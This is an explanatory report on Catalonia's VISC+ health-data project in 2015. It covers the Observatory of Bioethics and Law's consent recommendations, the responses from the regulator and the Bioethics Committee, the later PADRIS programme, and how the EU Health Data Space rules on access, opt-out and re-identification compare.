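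The article numbers here are those of the EHDS regulation as adopted in February 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) concerns a correction to the Hungarian version only. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* (2026) sets out how the EHDS Board, a coordinating body, will operate. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) could bring a larger, indirect change. It does not list the EHDS among the laws it would amend, but it would amend the GDPR and repeal the Data Governance Act, both of which the EHDS refers to. European doctors objected in CPME's *Calling for credibility of digital regulations in Europe* (2026) that the package would considerably weaken safeguards on reusing personal data, particularly health data in AI.

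Under the EHDS, a university or company applies to a national health data access body. It must explain its purpose and the expected benefit and, if it wants pseudonymised data, why anonymised data would not be enough (Article 67). If the body grants a permit, the applicant works on the data in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system that records who does what. The applicant can download only non-personal data, and the access body checks what it wants to download (Article 73). Anyone who tries to re-identify a patient risks a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher (Article 64).

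The EHDS protects better against re-identification than the group's proposal. A VISC+ client would have received an extract and could have compared it with any other data it held, whereas an EHDS applicant must declare any other data set it plans to bring into the secure environment. The regulation's introduction also reflects some of the group's doubts, stating that a risk of re-identification remains even after state-of-the-art anonymisation, especially for rare diseases.

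Under Article 53, only public bodies can access data for public-health tasks, policymaking and official statistics. Companies can also access data for scientific research, which includes developing products and training algorithms, if the aim is to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. The university team and the drug company would therefore follow the same procedure, and neither would need patients' consent. This is the regulation's largest departure from the group's scheme. It largely avoids the problem of joint research, because permission depends more on a project's purpose than on who owns or funds it.

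The EHDS is stricter with insurers than the document is. Article 54 prohibits using the data to refuse people insurance or change their premiums, individually or as groups, and makes no exception for consent. It also prohibits using the data for advertising or marketing. However, researchers must publish their results, normally within 18 months (Article 61), and an insurer could base its questions to applicants on a published finding. The prohibition might not apply then, because the insurer would not have obtained any data through a permit.

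Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later (Article 71). A 2024 paper by the Council of the European Union describes this right, and exceptions to it for public-interest purposes, as part of the agreement on the regulation. Opting out does not affect permits that an access body has already granted, and it works only if somebody can still identify the person's data in the data set.

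Recommendation 4 requires patients to agree before researchers use their records, whereas an opt-out lets researchers use the records of anyone who has not objected, including patients who have never heard of the EHDS. An opt-out avoids much of the cost and bias of asking everyone, but it gives real control only to people who know about it. According to the regulation's introduction, national governments cannot use their own ethics rules to bring back a general consent requirement. But Article 51 lets them add stricter safeguards for genetic data and biobanks, which partly addresses the group's concern about relatives.

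The European Health Data Space (EHDS) lets governments allow public-health bodies, and others working for them, to use the data of people who have opted out. The purpose must be an important public one, and there must be no other timely and effective way to get the data. The document's Recommendation 5 also puts some public research ahead of individual choice, but it only excuses researchers from asking for consent and doesn't let them override an explicit refusal.

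The group's other demands fare unevenly:

| What the group wanted | What the EHDS provides |
|---|---|
| Anonymisation inside the administration | Access bodies or the original data holders can do it, and can delegate it to contractors |
| An external body that represents society | Public access bodies that decide on applications and also monitor users; they must avoid conflicts of interest and cooperate with patients' representatives (Articles 55 and 57) |
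| An answer for each citizen about who has their data and why | A public record of who received access to which data sets, and for what purpose (Article 58) |
| A clear return of benefits to citizens | Published results, and access fees in proportion to costs (Articles 61 and 62) |

Producing the public record does not require finding an individual patient in a file, so it avoids the conflict between tracing and anonymity. The access bodies are further from what the group wanted, because the same institution can grant a permit, collect the fee and check whether the user obeys the rules. Article 55 requires safeguards against conflicts between these tasks, but not a separate supervisor with members from the public.

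On profits, the regulation's introduction says only that research should contribute to new medicines at "affordable and fair prices", and no article makes this a duty. A company could pay the access fee, use Catalan records to develop a hepatitis drug, and then negotiate the drug's price with the Catalan health service as it would for any other drug.

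## How was the document received, and what replaced VISC+?

When the Observatory presented its document on the morning of 29 January 2015, AQuAS had already dropped its plan to hand VISC+ to a private company, the part of the project that critics disliked most. AQuAS would now supply data only to accredited research centres and public health providers in Catalonia.

### Who caused the retreat?

The order of events rules out the trade news site Smart & Health's claim that the Generalitat changed course in response to the document's recommendations. El País put the AQuAS announcement two hours before the document's presentation, Diario Médico put it three hours before, and La Vanguardia had the news in that morning's print edition. Casado and colleagues reproduce all these reports.

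The decision had been made at least a day earlier. According to the *Memòria de 2015* of the Comitè de Bioètica de Catalunya, the annual report of the government's advisory committee on bioethics, Argimon presented VISC+ to the committee on 28 January and told its members that drug, biotechnology and insurance companies could not be users.

The Observatory's earlier criticism may still have helped. Its members had been attacking VISC+ in El País since November, and in early January Casado had announced that the document would appear at the end of the month, so AQuAS knew roughly when to expect it. ABC listed bioethics committees, political parties and trade unions among those who had put pressure on the government. But Parliament, which had halted the tender, and the APDCAT, which had held several meetings with AQuAS about its objections, had more power over the project than a university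 group did.

Argimon told La Vanguardia that AQuAS could not start a strategic project against public opposition, and that the important thing was to begin, even with lower expectations. The newspaper added that AQuAS wanted to avoid a dispute during an election period.

Under the new plan, AQuAS would itself pay for the work, partly with European regional development funds. About twenty research centres would receive data for free. AQuAS admitted that it could now support only a limited number of studies, and less complex ones than planned. Argimon did not rule out a return to the original scale.

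The three coordinators welcomed the changes but called them insufficient, though they said they had not had time to study them in depth. They still wanted express consent and a debate in Parliament and in society, which was consistent with their document. The new plan removed most of the commercial element and reduced the number of people who could try to re-identify a patient, but AQuAS still did not intend to ask patients for permission.

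### In the press

Most newspapers covered the document as part of the story about the government's retreat. Several medical and regional outlets reprinted much of the university's press release, and few reporters tested the group's technical claims.

Smart & Health, for example, quoted Casado as saying that sex, date of birth and postal district are enough to know "90 per cent" who somebody is. This resembles Sweeney's American estimate, but she counted unique combinations of details, not people who could be named. Llàcer was more careful, saying that defenders of privacy did not want to hinder progress but that people have a right to control information about themselves.

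VISC+ had some defenders outside the government. Genís Roca, who ran a consultancy on digital transformation, said at the bar association's debate on 28 January that he was happy for the law to regulate such a project clearly, but he objected to stopping it and leaving Catalonia without digital medical records. This was a poor argument for VISC+, because doctors already had the shared record, HC3, and could go on using it whether or not AQuAS supplied the data to anyone else.

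### The board wants the old plan back

On 16 February the board of AQuAS, which included well-known health economists, voted to develop VISC+ in full "as soon as possible", with private partners, as originally designed. It accepted the public version only as a first phase. It also asked the APDCAT and the Bioethics Committee to speed up their reports.

El Mundo and ABC reported this as another U-turn. La Vanguardia called it half a reversal, which was more accurate because the public version remained in place. Sources on the board told the newspaper that this temporary arrangement looked fairly stable, given the coming elections.

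The board argued that research depends on public-private collaboration. It noted that half of Catalan research centres' resources were private, a share it said was much lower than in other European countries. But a research centre can depend on private money without a private contractor running a data service. Even under the public version, a company could pay an accredited centre for a study, and the centre could then apply for the data.

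Private partners would mainly have brought investment in the service and direct access for companies. AQuAS itself had said that the public version would support fewer studies, so the board's argument about scale was reasonable.

The ombudsman, Rafael Ribó, was also still investigating. His office had told El País in January that it had received only one or two complaints about VISC+ and had opened the inquiry because of the public criticism. It was concerned that the intended use of the data was unclear. At that point it expected to finish in April or May.

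### The regulator's second opinion

In March, AQuAS sent the regulator, APDCAT, a revised plan in nine documents. APDCAT's *Dictamen en relació amb el Projecte per donar valor a la informació* (2015), dated 16 April, approved of the main changes. AQuAS had limited the project's purposes to medical research and evaluation of the health system. It would no longer give identifiable records to anyone, even with consent. It had cut its long catalogue of services to data for studies, statistical analyses and reports. It had also carried out a privacy impact assessment, which both APDCAT and the Observatory had wanted.

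Patients could now keep their data out of VISC+ without giving a reason. This went further than the existing legal right to object, which required a justification based on the person's own situation. The APDCAT welcomed the opt-out but wanted AQuAS to make it more prominent. AQuAS still had to explain how to use it, what would happen afterwards and where to find the forms.

The regulator found that the new plan was still inconsistent in places. In some papers, outside contractors had only technical tasks, such as building an analysis platform. Another paper set out two possible models without choosing between them, and in one of these the contractors would also design the services and make all the investments. The research ethics committee's role also varied between papers.

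In November 2014, the three health bodies signed a formal agreement with AQuAS under which it would process the data. The government published the agreement on 1 April 2015. It still allowed AQuAS to pass on identifiable data with consent, to use the data for purposes such as teaching and inspection, and to add future files. The APDCAT pointed out that none of these provisions fitted the new, scaled-back VISC+.

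AQuAS had also written that using anonymised data "guarantees" there is no risk to privacy. The regulator, the APDCAT, replied that zero risk of re-identification is unattainable. This was close to the Observatory's view, but instead of asking for express consent, the regulator recommended tighter controls on the people who received the data.

The APDCAT advised AQuAS to address a gap in the law by writing penalties into its contracts, such as fines, publicity for the breach or a ban on further requests. Data-protection law might not apply if a research centre tried to re-identify patients and failed, or used anonymised data for advertising, because nobody would have handled information about an identifiable person. The APDCAT also wanted recipients to prove that they had destroyed the data once a project no longer needed them.

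AQuAS had promised to reject any request from someone who "wanted" to combine VISC+ data with other sources. The regulator asked how the agency would know what an applicant wanted, and suggested looking instead for signs that the applicant could combine the data. The regulator was also puzzled that AQuAS excluded only health insurers, since a car insurer might also be interested in a driver's illnesses.

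### The Bioethics Committee backs an opt-out

The Bioethics Committee challenged the Observatory's position more directly than any other official body. Its members had generally approved of the aim of VISC+ when Argimon presented it in January, and a working group led by Màrius Morlans then drew up ethical guidelines. The committee adopted them on 15 April, with two separate opinions.

The Comitè de Bioètica de Catalunya held that consent should be implicit, so that AQuAS could use patients' anonymised data unless they objected. Its practical reasons were that the number of records is enormous and that nobody knows, when a doctor writes one, which future study might need it. It also argued, on grounds of solidarity, that because medical research improves care for everyone, citizens have a duty to contribute to it even when they gain nothing personally.

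Llàcer and colleagues had denied that patients owe their data in return for free treatment. The committee's argument is slightly different because it is based on the common good rather than a debt for services. The committee also let people refuse, and said that VISC+ should not start until AQuAS had clearly established how citizens could object.

| | Llàcer and colleagues | Revised VISC+, March 2015 | Bioethics Committee |
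|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' agreement | Express consent, with exceptions for some studies | Opt-out | Implicit consent with an opt-out |
| Access for companies | With express consent and a clear benefit to citizens | None as applicants | Later, for companies that mainly do biomedical research and development |
| Supervision | External body that represents society | Mostly audits by AQuAS | Ethics committees and an independent audit at least every two years |

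The committee wanted companies to pay the costs if AQuAS eventually admitted them. It would also have given patients' associations access and excluded health insurers, recruitment firms and advertisers. It asked AQuAS to publish the results of every study, including negative ones, and suggested that people with a disease help evaluate research on it.

The committee went further than the Observatory's recommendations on harm that can occur even when no one is named. It said that AQuAS should never supply data for a project whose results could directly or indirectly encourage discrimination against a group. This rule would be hard to apply, because almost any finding about who falls ill could interest an insurer.

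Other parts of the committee's position are less convincing. It blamed public fears largely on a mistaken communication strategy, although the APDCAT had found real gaps in the original plan. It also accepted eight legal purposes for using the data, including teaching, inspection and the management of health centres. The day after the guidelines were adopted, the APDCAT praised AQuAS for cutting the list to research and evaluation.

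Some members suggested a moratorium until the European institutions had taken a clearer position, but the majority disagreed. The committee noted that other parts of the public health system had been handling similar requests for years without the problems critics often mentioned.

### PADRIS

AQuAS never put the private version of VISC+ into operation. In 2017 it launched PADRIS, a public programme for health data analytics in research and innovation. The programme serves the health administration and researchers at accredited Catalan centres, public universities and public health providers, but companies cannot apply in their own right. Applicants need approval from a research ethics committee, and AQuAS removes identifying details before it supplies the data.

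An article in the Observatory's own journal, *Revista de Bioética y Derecho*, later claimed that the document had served as a reference for PADRIS. The two are clearly similar. Under PADRIS, a public body controls the data and prepares them itself, as recommendation 7 requires, and no contractor looks for customers. But AQuAS, after pressure from Parliament and the APDCAT, had announced most of this before the Observatory presented the document.

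PADRIS did not adopt the two most important proposals that distinguished the Observatory from the other critics. Researchers can use the data without each patient's express consent, and there is no external body representing Catalan society that can tell citizens who has their records. The people who designed PADRIS may well have read the document, but its influence on the programme's rules is hard to see.

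The Bioethics Committee's guidelines are a closer match to PADRIS. The committee wrote them at AQuAS's request, for research, innovation and evaluation, and accepted the use of patients' data without individual consent. The guidelines also started with the same group of public applicants as PADRIS. However, PADRIS did not follow the committee's recommendation to open the service to research companies once it was established.

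The EHDS will probably do that instead from 2029, whatever PADRIS allows.

### De Lecuona's later work

In September 2015 the Catalan government renewed the Bioethics Committee and appointed de Lecuona as a legal expert. The committee had adopted its position on VISC+ five months earlier, so she had no vote on it. Casado and Buisan, two other critics of the government at the Observatory, had been committee members in earlier years.

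In 2016 De Lecuona extended her 2014 complaint beyond VISC+ in a chapter of *De la solidaridad al mercado* ("From solidarity to the market"), a book edited by Casado. She argued that research tended to turn both biological samples and private information into merchandise.

By 2018 she was concentrating on research ethics committees. In an article in the Spanish public-health journal Gaceta Sanitaria, she argued that consent procedures were out of date because they were based on the assumption that anonymised data would stay anonymous. She wanted committees to learn new skills and to prevent opportunistic interests from being disguised as research. Both points are similar to those in the Observatory's document, and the second also resembles her own charge that VISC+ was a business in disguise.

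In 2020 she raised these concerns about the use of artificial intelligence and big data during the covid-19 pandemic. The same year she coordinated the Observatory's guidelines for committees that evaluate health projects using emerging technologies and personal data. They were meant to give these committees the practical help that recommendation 10 had not provided.

This approach is easier to carry out than asking millions of patients for consent, because committees already review research projects. But a committee can judge only the project submitted to it and has no power over what others later do with the published results.
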